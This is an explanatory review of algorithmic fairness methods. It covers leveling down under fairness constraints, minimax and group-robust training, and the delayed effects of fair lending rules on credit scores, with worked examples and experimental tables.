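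Engineers rarely choose such a step deliberately. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that it results from looking for the most accurate classifier that meets the criterion. Reclassifying people near the cut-off adds the fewest expected mistakes, and both groups have people there. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each group and selects 60% of A and 40% of B. Near the 50% cut-off, each group has one applicant for every percentage point of predicted probability. Lowering B's cut-off to 30% closes the gap and adds four expected mistakes. Lowering B's to 40% and raising A's to 60% also closes it, but adds only two. The most accurate solution therefore closes half the gap by selecting fewer applicants from A. If the lender could fund only 100 loans, B's ten extra loans would have to come from A. Without such a limit, B could have had them without A losing any.

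### When the classifier uses group membership

Yang and colleagues, who set out the shifted cut-offs for constrained lenders, also compared the best unconstrained rule with the best rule that meets demographic parity, equal opportunity or equal false positive rates within some tolerance. They call a group disadvantaged if the unconstrained rule gives it the lower value of the rate that the criterion equalises. They proved that if the classifier is attribute-aware, the two cut-offs shift in opposite directions, so the constraint never lowers the disadvantaged group's rate and never raises the advantaged group's. A tighter tolerance can only strengthen both effects.

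This rules out a loss for both groups, but it doesn't guarantee that B's selection rate will rise. The rate stayed at 38% under demographic parity because nobody in B had a score between the old cut-off and the new one. Even a higher rate may not benefit B. The additional people accepted from B are less likely to repay than those the lender already accepted, so B's predictive value falls or stays the same. Yang and colleagues warn that the extra defaults could damage the borrowers' credit and make the whole group look riskier.

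### When the classifier may not use it

In lending and some other fields, the law limits the use of group membership. A classifier that ignores group membership can still satisfy a fairness criterion, but only by changing how it treats features that are more common in one group than in the other.

Suppose the lender knows only whether applicants have a long or a short job history. Sixty of A's 100 applicants have a long one, and so do 20 of B's. Unconstrained, the lender accepts everyone with a long history and nobody else. It now has to reduce the 40-point gap in selection rates to 20 points. It has two simple ways to do so, each using a lottery:

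| Rule | Accepted from A | Accepted from B |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 60 | 20 |
| Refuse half of those with long histories | 30 | 10 |
| Accept half of those with short histories | 80 | 60 |

Whether refusing or accepting more people adds fewer mistakes depends on how likely each kind of applicant is to repay. If 60% of applicants with long histories and 20% of those with short histories would repay, refusing more people adds 8 expected mistakes and accepting more adds 36. A lender that wants to minimize mistakes therefore refuses more people, and both groups lose half their loans. If the figures are 90% and 45%, refusing more people adds 32 expected mistakes and accepting more adds 6, so the lender accepts more people and both groups gain loans. Exact parity would require the lender to treat long and short histories alike. Its most accurate option would then be to refuse all 200 applicants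 in the first case and accept them all in the second.

Yang and colleagues call the 20 people in B with long job histories "masked" candidates, because their features look typical of the other group. When the lender refuses some applicants for having features common in A, half of these 20 lose their loans along with people from A. If the lender could see group membership, and job history predicted repayment equally well in both groups, it would refuse only 20 people from A. That would add four mistakes rather than eight, and no one in B would lose a loan.

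Yang and colleagues give general conditions for each pattern. Let q(x) be the chance that a person with features x will repay, and c the unconstrained cut-off. For demographic parity, let ν(x) be the share of A with those features minus the share of B with them, divided by the share of all applicants with them. The constrained rule accepts a person if q(x) > c + λν(x), where λ is the weight on the gap. It is therefore stricter with people whose features are more common in A and more lenient with those whose features are more common in B. The ratio (q(x) − c)/ν(x) measures the accuracy lost per unit of gap closed when the lender changes its decision about people with those features.

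If this ratio is never higher for features typical of A than for features typical of B, the constraint only removes people, and neither group's rate can rise. If it is always lower for features typical of B, the constraint only adds people, and neither group's rate can fall. The first case above meets the first condition, with ratios of 0.10 for long histories and 0.45 for short ones. The second case meets the second, with ratios of 0.40 and 0.075. Both conditions are demanding because they must hold for every pairing of features typical of A with features typical of B. When neither holds, the constraint can remove some people and add others, and each group's net change depends on how many of its members are removed and how many are added. A group may gain at one tolerance and lose at another.

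Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, had earlier found a related effect in support vector machines, which separate people with a single boundary. They measured a group's welfare by the number of its members who receive a favourable decision. Whenever the constraint affects the solution, tightening it makes the classifier fit its data less well. They proved that from any solution with some remaining gap, the constraint can be tightened in a way that benefits neither group, and from some solutions, in a way that leaves both worse off. An organisation that always prefers the classifier with the smaller gap will therefore sometimes choose one that is worse for both groups.

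### When hiding group membership hurts everyone

In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked when excluding group membership is a mistake however one weighs accuracy against equality. They measured harm by each group's average loss from wrong decisions rather than by selection rates. By their definitions, an algorithm is more accurate if both groups' errors fall, and fairer if the difference between those errors shrinks.

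The answer depends on whether the available information is group-balanced, meaning that each group's best algorithm gives that group a lower error than the other group. Suppose the best algorithm for A has errors of 10% in A and 20% in B, and the best for B has 18% in A and 12% in B. These inputs are balanced, and some algorithm between the two gives equal errors, so someone who wants equality has no reason to raise both groups' errors. If the best algorithm for B instead has errors of 15% in A and 18% in B, the inputs are group-skewed, perhaps because B's records are poor. B's error is then already as low as the inputs allow, and narrowing the remaining gap means raising both groups' errors.

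Liang and colleagues then considered a regulator who controls the inputs while a firm chooses the most accurate algorithm. The regulator can ban an input or blur it, for instance by adding noise. Excluding group membership is worse for every regulator, however much they care about equality, exactly when the other permitted inputs are group-balanced. If those inputs are skewed, some regulators may be right to exclude it. If the firm may use group membership, banning any other input that matters to the decision is also worse for every regulator. On these assumptions, a university that could consider applicants' group would have no reason to discard test scores entirely. But the result compares a ban with ideally chosen blurring, which few real rules could achieve. Liang and colleagues also examined two healthcare datasets. One was skewed and the other was on the borderline of balance, so a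 regulator cannot assume that inputs are balanced.

### What happened in experiments

Theorems about the best possible rule leave out the damage that training can do. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) trained neural networks to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. They used cohorts from three American databases, with 198,644 hospital patients, about 8.1 million insured patients and 26,170 intensive-care patients. Combining databases, outcomes and three ways of grouping patients (by age, sex, or race and ethnicity) gave 25 test cases. In each, they applied six penalties for violating demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds, at ten strengths.

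One measure of the models' performance was how often they ranked a patient who had the outcome above one who did not. For readmission at the Stanford hospitals, the model without a fairness penalty did so 66% of the time for Black patients, 71% for white patients and 78% for Asian patients. The penalties usually narrowed the gaps they targeted, but they made several measures of performance worse within nearly every group. A penalty for unequal opportunity between age groups, for example, almost eliminated differences in predicted risk and made the ranking of patients much worse at every age.

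The results from these networks do not contradict the theorem about attribute-aware classifiers, even though the networks' inputs included age, sex and, where available, race. The theorem concerns selection rates and similar quantities, which a separate cut-off for each group can change without altering anyone's rank within the group, whereas the penalties had made the rankings themselves worse.

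In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in models that recognise features such as glasses in photographs of celebrities. They compared existing fairness methods with ordinary training, averaging over 13 features and using the dataset's "male" label to define two groups. Each fairness method lowered accuracy in both groups, and the gaps shrank because the better-served group lost more.

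A large image model can fit its training photos almost perfectly, so it makes almost no errors on them for either group and already meets any criterion that compares error rates. The gap appears only on new photos, where it depends on how well the model generalises. Enforcing the criterion on the training photos therefore doesn't help the group with more errors. It can still narrow the gap by making the model worse, since a classifier that guesses at random has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate across groups.

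Zietlow and colleagues got better results by generating synthetic faces, including extra ones for whichever group had the lowest accuracy on photos held back from training. The next table averages results over 32 features. For each feature, the four groups combine the "male" label with whether the person has that feature.

| Training photos and groups | Method | Overall accuracy | Lowest group accuracy | Gap in true positive rates |
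|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, two groups | Ordinary training | 89.4% | 85.7% | 23.2 points |
| 10,000, two groups | Synthetic faces added | 89.6% | 85.9% | 25.0 points |
| 160,000, four groups | Ordinary training | 87.4% | 61.7% | 22.0 points |
| 160,000, four groups | Synthetic faces added | 85.8% | 68.1% | 12.3 points |

With two groups, the worse-served group did slightly better even though the gap in true positive rates widened. A team that looked only at the gap would have rejected the better model. With four groups, the lowest accuracy rose by more than six points, while overall accuracy fell somewhat. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its worst-served group and collecting more real data for that group.

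Later results are more mixed. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples from two fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on income and credit data, with slightly larger decision trees in the Fairlearn test. The disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's fell, so only the advantaged group lost. Reports usually give the gap between groups rather than each group's rate, so they would not have shown this. The COMPAS model that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai brought closest to demographic parity became less accurate for every group, but it also wrongly labeled many fewer Black defendants as high-risk. Whether a group is worse off therefore depends on which consequences are considered.

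### When the constraint counts the wrong benefit

Every criterion depends on an assumption about what people gain from a decision. Demographic parity treats all loans as equally valuable, and equal opportunity counts only loans to people who will repay. In *Protecting the Protected Group*, Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019) show that when a regulator's assumption differs from the borrowers' real interests, the constraint can hurt the group it should protect, even if the bank uses group membership and complies perfectly.

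Suppose a bank approves 50 of 100 applicants from group B and 40 of 100 from group A. Each loan is worth $1,000 to a borrower in B and $2,000 to a borrower in A, because borrowers in A have no other source of money. B is the worse-off group, with a total benefit of $50,000 against A's $80,000. A regulator who counts only loans concludes that B is favoured and requires demographic parity. If the bank then approves 45 applicants from each group, B's benefit falls to $45,000 and A's rises to $90,000.

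The regulator can avoid this without knowing the exact value of every loan. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the constraint helps the disadvantaged group as long as the assumed and real benefits agree on which group is disadvantaged. That is much easier to find out, for example by asking a sample of borrowers from each group what a loan would do for them.

### When a constrained firm learns less

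The theorems above take the classifier's information as given. But a firm decides how much to spend on data and models, and a constraint can change that decision. In *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, Fu, Aseri and colleagues modelled a profit-maximising firm whose algorithm separates good applicants from bad ones less well in the protected group than in the regular group. They compared equal opportunity with equal treatment, under which the firm ignores group membership and uses one threshold.

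In one illustration, a bank has ten applicants in each of two groups. With a single threshold of 50%, it approves six regular and five protected applicants. Among those who would repay, it approves 71% of the regular group but only 50% of the protected group. To equalise these rates, the bank has to refuse some safer applicants from the regular group, accept riskier ones from the protected group, or both. Better predictions now earn it less than they would under a single threshold, so it spends less on them and they become less accurate. The bank then raises both thresholds to avoid applicants who would not repay. In a risky market, this increase can outweigh the initial cut in the protected group's threshold. Both groups then get fewer approvals than under a single threshold, and the bank earns less too.

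Fu and colleagues tested two replies. The first is that approving more protected applicants would give the firm better data about them over time. In the model, however, fewer approvals mean the data improve more slowly. The second is that fairer treatment would encourage people in the protected group to become better applicants. But even when the two groups had equal shares of good applicants under equal opportunity, the firm invested less.

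The model shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. Its result also seems to conflict with Liao and Naghizadeh's argument that a constraint gives a firm more reason to correct its data about a small group. Both can be true if the firm can choose where to spend, because a constraint may weaken its reason to improve the model overall while strengthening its reason to improve data on the group the model serves worst. A regulator could therefore require a minimum accuracy for each group as well as limiting the gap between groups.

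### Is equality worth having if nobody gains?

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that developers of fair classifiers can rarely justify leveling down. Missing more cancers in white patients harms them and makes no Black patient healthier. Withdrawing a benefit rather than sharing it can also express contempt for the people who asked to be included, even though everyone then has equal access. For example, when a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971.

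According to the leveling-down objection to egalitarianism, if equality is good in itself, then making people more equal by harming some and helping nobody is an improvement in at least one respect. Critics find this absurd, often because they think an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Strict egalitarians accept the implication, since they hold that inequality is bad even when it has no bad effects. Most egalitarians are pluralists who value welfare as well as equality, so they can say that closing the pools was better in one respect but worse overall. Liang and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which 31% of participants chose a more equal division of payoffs even though another would have left someone better off and nobody worse off.

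Another egalitarian reply appeals to later benefits. Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences during a legal dispute over same-sex marriage, which put pressure on the state to extend marriage to everyone. Similarly, a developer could withhold a model that works well only for the majority, to give its owner a commercial reason to improve it for others. Sometimes an advantage is too scarce to extend to everyone, as when a college cannot fund every team as generously as its leading men's team. These arguments depend on a specific benefit that someone can identify and check. They do little to justify lowering the accuracy of cancer screening, because detecting one patient's cancer does not usually prevent a hospital from detecting another's.

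Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum rate that every group must reach. An organisation cannot meet such a minimum by treating the better-served group worse. On the Adult data, the researchers raised women's selection rate to match men's without lowering the men's rate, although this typically reduces accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity does. The minimum has to apply to something that benefits people. For example, a minimum selection rate of 56% would make the lender give B the 18 extra loans, about 16 of which would end in default. A minimum true positive rate is also flawed, because the lender could meet it by accepting everyone.

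## Is it better to minimise the worst group's error?

Suppose a lender is choosing between two classifiers. The first is wrong about 25% of the applicants in each of two groups. The second is wrong about 20% in one group and 10% in the other. A lender using the equal error rate criterion would choose the first, although the second has a lower error rate in both groups. A lender using a minimax objective would choose the second, because its worst-group error is 20% rather than 25%. The minimax objective is to find the classifier h that minimises maxₖ eₖ(h), where eₖ(h) is the error rate in group k.

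No group has a higher error under the minimax classifier than under any available classifier with equal errors across groups. An equal-error classifier's worst-group error is the error all its groups share, and the minimax classifier's worst-group error is no higher than that. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) proved this in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*. They also pointed out that an organisation that still wants equality can start from the minimax classifier and add mistakes in the better-served groups until the errors match, which is leveling down.

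The minimax classifier has no such advantage over the unconstrained classifier. It may make many more mistakes in the better-served groups, because any gain for the worst group justifies a loss elsewhere, as long as no other group becomes the new worst. A lender with this objective would prefer error rates of 20% and 19% in two groups to rates of 21% and 5%. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) warns of the same problem in medical prognosis, where maximising the lowest performance can mean passing up a large overall improvement that would only slightly reduce performance for the worst-served patients. As a compromise, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) propose in *Minimax Group Fairness* setting a maximum error for every group and choosing the most accurate classifier that stays within it. With a maximum of 21%, the lender could keep the error rates of 21% and 5%.

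The basic objective also ranks a classifier with group errors of 20% and 10% equal to one with errors of 20% and 20%. Martinez and colleagues rule out the second classifier by requiring that no available classifier be better for one group and at least as good for all the others. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) goes further and minimises the second-highest error, then the third-highest, and so on.

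If a lender may use a separate rule for each group, it can minimise worst-group error by using the most accurate rule for each. The lender from the earlier sections already does this when it accepts the high scorers in A and B, so aiming to minimise worst-group error would not change its decisions or the 18-point gap in selection rates. The objective matters when groups have to share a model, either because the law forbids using group membership or because one group has too few records to train its own model.

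### How minimax training works

Diana and colleagues treat training as a game between a learner, who fits models, and a regulator, who decides how much each group counts:

1. Give each group a weight equal to its share of the data.
2. Train the model that minimises the weighted sum of the groups' errors.
3. Measure each group's error under that model.
4. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × error), where η is a step size. Groups with higher errors gain weight relative to the others.
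5. Return to step 2. After the last round, keep all the models and pick one at random for each decision.

If two groups start with equal weights and have errors of 30% and 10%, one update with a step size of 1 changes their shares of the total weight to 55% and 45%.

The procedure ends with a random choice of model because retraining can alternate between favouring one group and the other. One round may produce errors of 30% in the first group and 10% in the second, and the next may reverse them. Using each model for half the decisions gives an expected error of 20% in both groups, which perhaps no single model could achieve.

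With K groups, ln K / (2ε²) rounds bring the worst-group error within ε of the lowest possible. For four groups and a tolerance of five percentage points, that is about 280 rounds. The proof assumes that every round finds the model with the lowest weighted error. This is possible for linear regression, but there is no efficient way to do it for most classifiers, so for them the method is a heuristic without this guarantee.

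Martinez and colleagues also reweight and retrain, but they keep the single best model instead of a random mixture. They raise the weight only of groups whose error is at or above the lowest worst-group error found so far. Retraining a large neural network hundreds of times would take too much computation, so Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adjust the weights continually during a single training run. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. All three methods require each person's group label during training, but the finished model can be attribute-blind.

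### What the first experiments found

On the COMPAS data, Diana and colleagues compared minimax training with a method that equalises errors across groups defined by race and by sex. The minimax model's error rates ranged from about 29.5% to 32.5% across groups, while the equal-error model's ranged from about 38% to 39%, so even the groups that had started with the highest errors did worse when errors were equalised. On Seoul bicycle rental data grouped by season, equalising errors raised them for winter and autumn and lowered them for no season. Both comparisons measured errors on the training data, so they don't show how well the methods predict new cases.

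Martinez and colleagues did test on new cases. They predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, and divided the patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether they actually died.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 points |
| Minimax | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |
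| Minimax, then adjusted towards equal accuracy | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 points |

Ordinary training did worst for patients who died, because most patients survive and a model can score well by predicting survival. Minimax training correctly predicted far more of the deaths but raised many more false alarms among survivors, which is why average accuracy fell by 13 points. The final adjustment narrowed the gap by almost six points without helping the worst group. The gain was much smaller on the Adult income data, where a linear model's accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.0% for men and fell from 92.3% to 91.9% for women.

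Sagawa and colleagues studied models that rely on shortcuts. In their Waterbirds photographs, most waterbirds appear against water, so a model can do well on average by using the background and still fail on waterbirds photographed on land. In the CelebA photographs, few blond people are men. In MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, words such as "never" usually but not always signal a contradiction. Each cell below gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy.

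| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Ordinary training | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 97.0%, 63.7% | 95.1%, 88.0% | 93.5%, 91.4% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.9%, 47.8% | 92.9%, 83.3% | 92.9%, 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.8%, 66.4% | 81.2%, 64.8% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

Equal sampling, which is simpler, achieved most of the gain on the two sets of photographs but failed on the sentences.

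An organisation that works with tabular data, such as loan applications, may not need a special method. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (2022) found that ordinary tree-based models such as XGBoost matched group DRO and several fairness methods on worst-group accuracy. *M²FGB* (2025) built the minimax objective into models of this type and achieved results competitive with other fairness methods.

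### Small groups and missing labels

The gains in the table depended on preventing the networks from memorising their training data. With standard settings, group DRO reached perfect accuracy on every group of CelebA training photos but only 41.1% on new photos of the worst group, the same as ordinary training. The method has nothing to correct when a model makes no errors in training, which was also the problem with equality constraints on image models. Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy to 86.7% by penalising large model weights much more strongly, or to 88.3% by instead stopping training early. They also added a term proportional to 1/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, since small groups are the easiest to memorise. On Waterbirds, this term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

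These remedies are unreliable when groups are very small. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cut several image datasets to 1,000 images, which left eight training and two validation images in each of the smallest groups. They then applied group DRO to models that had already learned a shortcut. Worst-group accuracy rose from 42.1% to 75.6% on one set of tissue images, barely changed on one hair-colour task (38.2% to 39.4%), and fell from 7.3% to 4.8% on one smile-recognition task. With two validation images, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a team has almost no basis for choosing between models.

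Group DRO also protects only the groups that someone has labelled. Delzer and Bender tried a tool that infers groups from the image features a model relies on. With the inferred labels, worst-group accuracy on the same tissue images was 38.6%, lower than before the correction. On the hair-colour task, where the relevant groups were men and women, the tool produced no usable labels. A lender that guesses its applicants' race from names or addresses runs a similar risk.

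Defining more groups protects more people but makes the worst group's measured accuracy less reliable. Suppose a classifier is right about 80% of the people in every group, and its developers test it on 20 people from each. The chance that at least one group will show an accuracy of 60% or less is about 12% with four groups and about 88% with 64. The developers may then spend their effort on a group that scored low only by chance. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) recommends choosing models by their accuracy on the three worst groups together, which almost always gave fairer results in its tests with 64 groups.

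### When one group is harder to predict

Suppose groups A and B share a model, and the lowest error it could reach is 10% in A and 40% in B, because B's outcomes depend more on luck. One candidate model has errors of 10% in A and 41% in B, and another has 25% and 40%. Under the minimax objective, the second is better, although it raises A's error by 15 points to lower B's by one. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) reports simulations in which group DRO's model moved closer to the noisiest groups as their noise increased, and performed worse on the others.

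Agarwal and Zhang proposed a remedy in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022). They minimise the largest excess error, or regret, across groups. A group's excess error is its error minus the lowest error the same type of model could reach for that group. The largest excess error is one point for the first candidate and 15 points for the second, so the first is better by this measure.

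Nobody knows the lowest achievable error, and it is hard to estimate for small groups. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, estimated it by training a separate model for each group and testing it on patients held back from training. They measured loss, which penalises confident mistakes more than less confident ones. Using a survey of 17,005 American adults, they assigned each group different health information so that some groups were harder to predict. Their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 64.5%, against 62.8% for the best alternative. When the groups kept their original information and were about equally predictable, plain group DRO on the features the groups shared had a lower worst-group loss than their method.

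The method did worse than the methods it was compared with on heart-disease records from four hospitals when each hospital had to use different features. For a Swiss hospital with only 123 patients, a safety margin for uncertainty cut the estimate of the lowest achievable loss from 0.237 to 0.027. This made it look as if the hospital's loss could be reduced much further than it probably could. Konti and colleagues think such unreliable estimates are a likely reason for the poor result.

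Even with a perfect estimate, minimising the largest excess error can make one group's predictions worse than simply predicting the average. In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) predicted the incomes of workers in North Dakota from their age. Compared with predicting the average for everyone, using age could improve predictions about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimising the largest excess error gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement and white workers −74%, so predictions for white workers were worse than if the model had ignored age. The two groups' excess errors were nearly equal because 18% of the larger possible improvement is about the same as 174% of the smaller one.

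Han and colleagues instead measure each group's improvement as a fraction of the most it could gain, and maximise the smallest fraction. They prove that no group can end up worse off than under the starting prediction, and here both groups receive 57%. But non-white workers' share falls by 25 points, and their possible improvement is ten times as large as white workers', so their average loss is about twice white workers' average gain. Whether this is fairer depends on whether a group is entitled to a share of its possible improvement or to an amount of accuracy.

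Such differences in predictability seem to be common. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of state, feature and grouping in American census data. The two groups' possible improvements were within about 25% of each other in only 27% of the combinations. However, each model used a single feature, and the differences may be smaller in models with more information.

Both remedies take the available data as given. If a bank keeps poor records on B, the lowest achievable error for B is high, so a large error for B can count as a small excess. A bank that minimises excess error should therefore report each group's plain error too. Konti and colleagues prove that recording an additional test can lower a group's best achievable loss but never raise it, so better data may help B more than any change of objective.

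### Which mistakes count

Total error treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful approval as equally bad. In the lender's group B, 30 of 100 applicants would repay. Refusing all 100 gives an error rate of 30%, and so does accepting 24 who would repay and 24 who would default. The first policy turns away every creditworthy applicant, while the second turns away only six of them but leaves 24 people with loans they cannot repay. A minimax objective based on total error gives both policies the same score for this group.

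Minimising only one kind of mistake doesn't solve this because, as Diana and colleagues note, a classifier that never predicts a positive has a false positive rate of zero in every group. They instead set a maximum false positive rate for every group. On the COMPAS data, the most accurate model had a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. Limiting the rate to 5% in every group gave an overall error of 39%, and reducing it to zero gave 44%.

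Another solution is to define groups by outcome as well as by characteristic, as the intensive-care and CelebA experiments did. The error rate among blond men is then the share of blond men the model misses, and the worst-group error is the highest miss rate or false alarm rate in any group. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) takes a similar approach. At each training step, its method finds the group whose sick patients receive the lowest predicted risk and the group whose healthy patients receive the highest, and penalises the model for both. Grouping by outcome still treats a 20% miss rate and a 20% false alarm rate as equally bad, which may be wrong for a cancer test or a bail hearing.

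None of these versions corrects wrong records, and Martinez and colleagues state that they assume the records are trustworthy. For the lender whose records list 10 of B's 30 repayers as defaulters, refusing everyone in B produces an error of 20% according to the records, and accepting B's high scorers produces 26%. A lender that minimises worst-group error would therefore refuse all of B, as the unconstrained lender does, and raise B's true error from 20% to 30%.

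## How can equal approval rates hurt the group they favour?

The extra borrowers that a fairness constraint brings in are usually less likely to repay, and each default damages the borrower's credit record. If enough of them default, the group's average credit score falls and its members find it harder to borrow next time. Equal approval rates can therefore leave a group worse off than before the bank lent to anyone.

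In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied how lending decisions later change the disadvantaged group's average score. They compared a bank that only maximises profit with banks that must also satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity. Either criterion can raise the average, leave it unchanged or lower it. The result depends on each group's size and scores, and on how much a default reduces the bank's profit and the borrower's score.

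### One round of lending

In the model, an applicant with credit score x repays with probability p(x), which rises with the score. Two people with the same score are equally likely to repay, whatever their group. The groups differ only in how many of their members have each score.

If a borrower repays, the bank gains u₊ and the borrower's score rises by c₊. If the borrower defaults, the bank loses u₋ and the score falls by c₋. The expected effects of approving someone are therefore:

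Bank's profit: u(x) = u₊ × p(x) − u₋ × (1 − p(x))

Borrower's score change: Δ(x) = c₊ × p(x) − c₋ × (1 − p(x))

Liu and colleagues used a gain of 75 points for repayment and a loss of 150 for default. If p is a borrower's chance of repaying, the expected change is 225p − 150, so borrowers gain on average only if p is above 150/225, or two-thirds. The bank with the 80% cut-off loses $4 on each default for every $1 it earns on a repaid loan, so it expects to make 5p − 4 dollars. Applicants whose chance of repaying is between two-thirds and 80% would benefit on average from a loan that the bank doesn't want to make.

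A refused applicant's score stays the same. The group's average score change is the total of its borrowers' expected changes divided by the number of people in the group, including those refused. The model covers only one round of lending. Designers usually know when they will next review a system, and over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than the bank's decisions. Models with many rounds can give different results. The same structure fits other decisions that can go badly for the person selected, such as admitting a student who may not graduate.

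### The outcome curve

Suppose we divide the disadvantaged group, B, into five equal bands by credit score. The last column shows the average change across all of B if the bank approves that band and every band above it.

| Band | Chance of repaying | Expected score change if approved | Bank's expected profit per loan | Selection rate in B | Average change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 90% | +52.5 | +$0.50 | 20% | +10.5 |
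| Second | 70% | +7.5 | −$0.50 | 40% | +12 |
| Third | 50% | −37.5 | −$1.50 | 60% | +4.5 |
| Fourth | 30% | −82.5 | −$2.50 | 80% | −12 |
| Lowest | 20% | −105 | −$3.00 | 100% | −33 |

Liu and colleagues' outcome curve plots a group's average change in score against its selection rate. B's curve starts at zero, peaks at a selection rate of 40%, and crosses zero again at about 65%. Above that rate the bank causes active harm, because B's average score falls.

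Relative harm depends on what the bank would have done without a constraint. This bank would have approved only the highest band, giving B an average gain of 10.5 points. B gains more than that at selection rates between 20% and 44%. Between 44% and 65%, B still gains, but by less than 10.5 points, so it suffers relative harm. Rates below 20% also cause relative harm, because the bank then refuses people who would probably have repaid.

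The curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases as the selection rate rises. The slope at any point is the expected change for the next person approved. The bank approves the highest scorers first, so each new person scores no higher than the last and adds no more to the average. In the example, the five bands add 10.5, 1.5, −7.5, −16.5 and −21 points. Once the curve starts to fall, it therefore cannot rise again. If selection could never hurt anyone, as with a free service, the curve would never fall and a group could not have too many approvals.

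The curve assumes that the bank ranks applicants by score and approves those with the highest scores. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any given selection rate, this is best for both the bank and the group. If the bank instead approved 40% of B at random, B's average score would fall by 13.2 points rather than rise by 12. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender can satisfy demographic parity while choosing carelessly in one group. Their objection matters even more when defaults damage people's credit.

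### Why the unconstrained bank causes no active harm

Liu and colleagues assume that whenever a loan is profitable for the bank on average, it also raises the borrower's score on average. Under the formulas above, the bank's ratio of loss to gain must then be higher than the borrower's, as it is here (4 versus 2). The assumption is reasonable for ordinary lending, since a bank can lose the whole amount lent but earns only the interest.

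An unconstrained bank therefore cannot cause active harm to either group. Everyone it approves has a positive expected change, so the average over the group cannot be negative. For the same reason, its selection rate never goes past the peak of the outcome curve, but it may stop well before the peak. In the example, the bank refuses the second band, whose members would gain 7.5 points each on average if approved, so a constraint that made it approve them could help the group.

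The guarantee fails for a lender that can profit from loans that hurt its customers. Suppose high fees let a lender break even when only 25% of its borrowers repay. Even without a fairness constraint, it would approve the top four bands and lower B's average score by 12 points. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) cites research from 2009 showing that profit-maximising loans can harm borrowers.

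### When demographic parity selects too many

The advantaged group, A, has five bands, with repayment chances of 98%, 95%, 90%, 85% and 60%. The bank expects to earn $0.90, $0.75, $0.50 and $0.25 per loan in the top four bands and to lose $1 per loan in the lowest. Without a fairness constraint, it approves 80% of A and 20% of B.

Under demographic parity, raising the common selection rate means approving the next people in line in A and in B together. The bank keeps raising it as long as:

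(A's share of applicants × profit on the next person in A) + (B's share × profit on the next person in B) > 0

Between 20% and 80%, the first term is positive and the second is negative. Each unprofitable loan to B allows the bank to keep making profitable loans to A. A loan to someone in B's fourth band loses the bank $2.50, but if A has 19 applicants for every one in B, the 19 matching loans in A earn $4.75 in total. The bank therefore makes the loan, even though the borrower has a 70% chance of defaulting. As A grows relative to B, more of these loans become worth making and the common approval rate rises.

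The next table shows the most profitable policy under each criterion for four sizes of A. In every row, B's selection rate without a constraint is 20% and its average change is +10.5.

| A's share of applicants | Demographic parity: selection rate in B | Average change in B | Equal opportunity: selection rate in B | Average change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | +10.5 | 20% | +10.5 |
| 50% | 40% | +12 | 40% | +12 |
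| 82% | 60% | +4.5 | 45% | +10.2 |
| 95% | 80% | −12 | 69% | −3 |

When A is small, the bank levels down, reaching parity by cutting A's selection rate from 80% to 20%. When the groups are the same size, parity helps B a little, but it halves the number of loans to A and cuts A's average gain from 45.6 points to 26.9. When A makes up 82% of applicants, parity causes B relative harm, and at 95% it causes active harm. B is therefore most at risk when it is a small minority, although small minorities are often the groups such a rule is meant to protect.

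Liu and colleagues prove this more generally. Suppose that applying the unconstrained bank's selection rate for A to B would lower B's average score. Demographic parity then causes active harm whenever B's share of applicants is small enough. They also prove that demographic parity helps B for a range of group sizes if the unconstrained bank selects a larger share of A than of B and its rate for B is below the peak of B's curve. In the example, that range is 25% to 60% of applicants.

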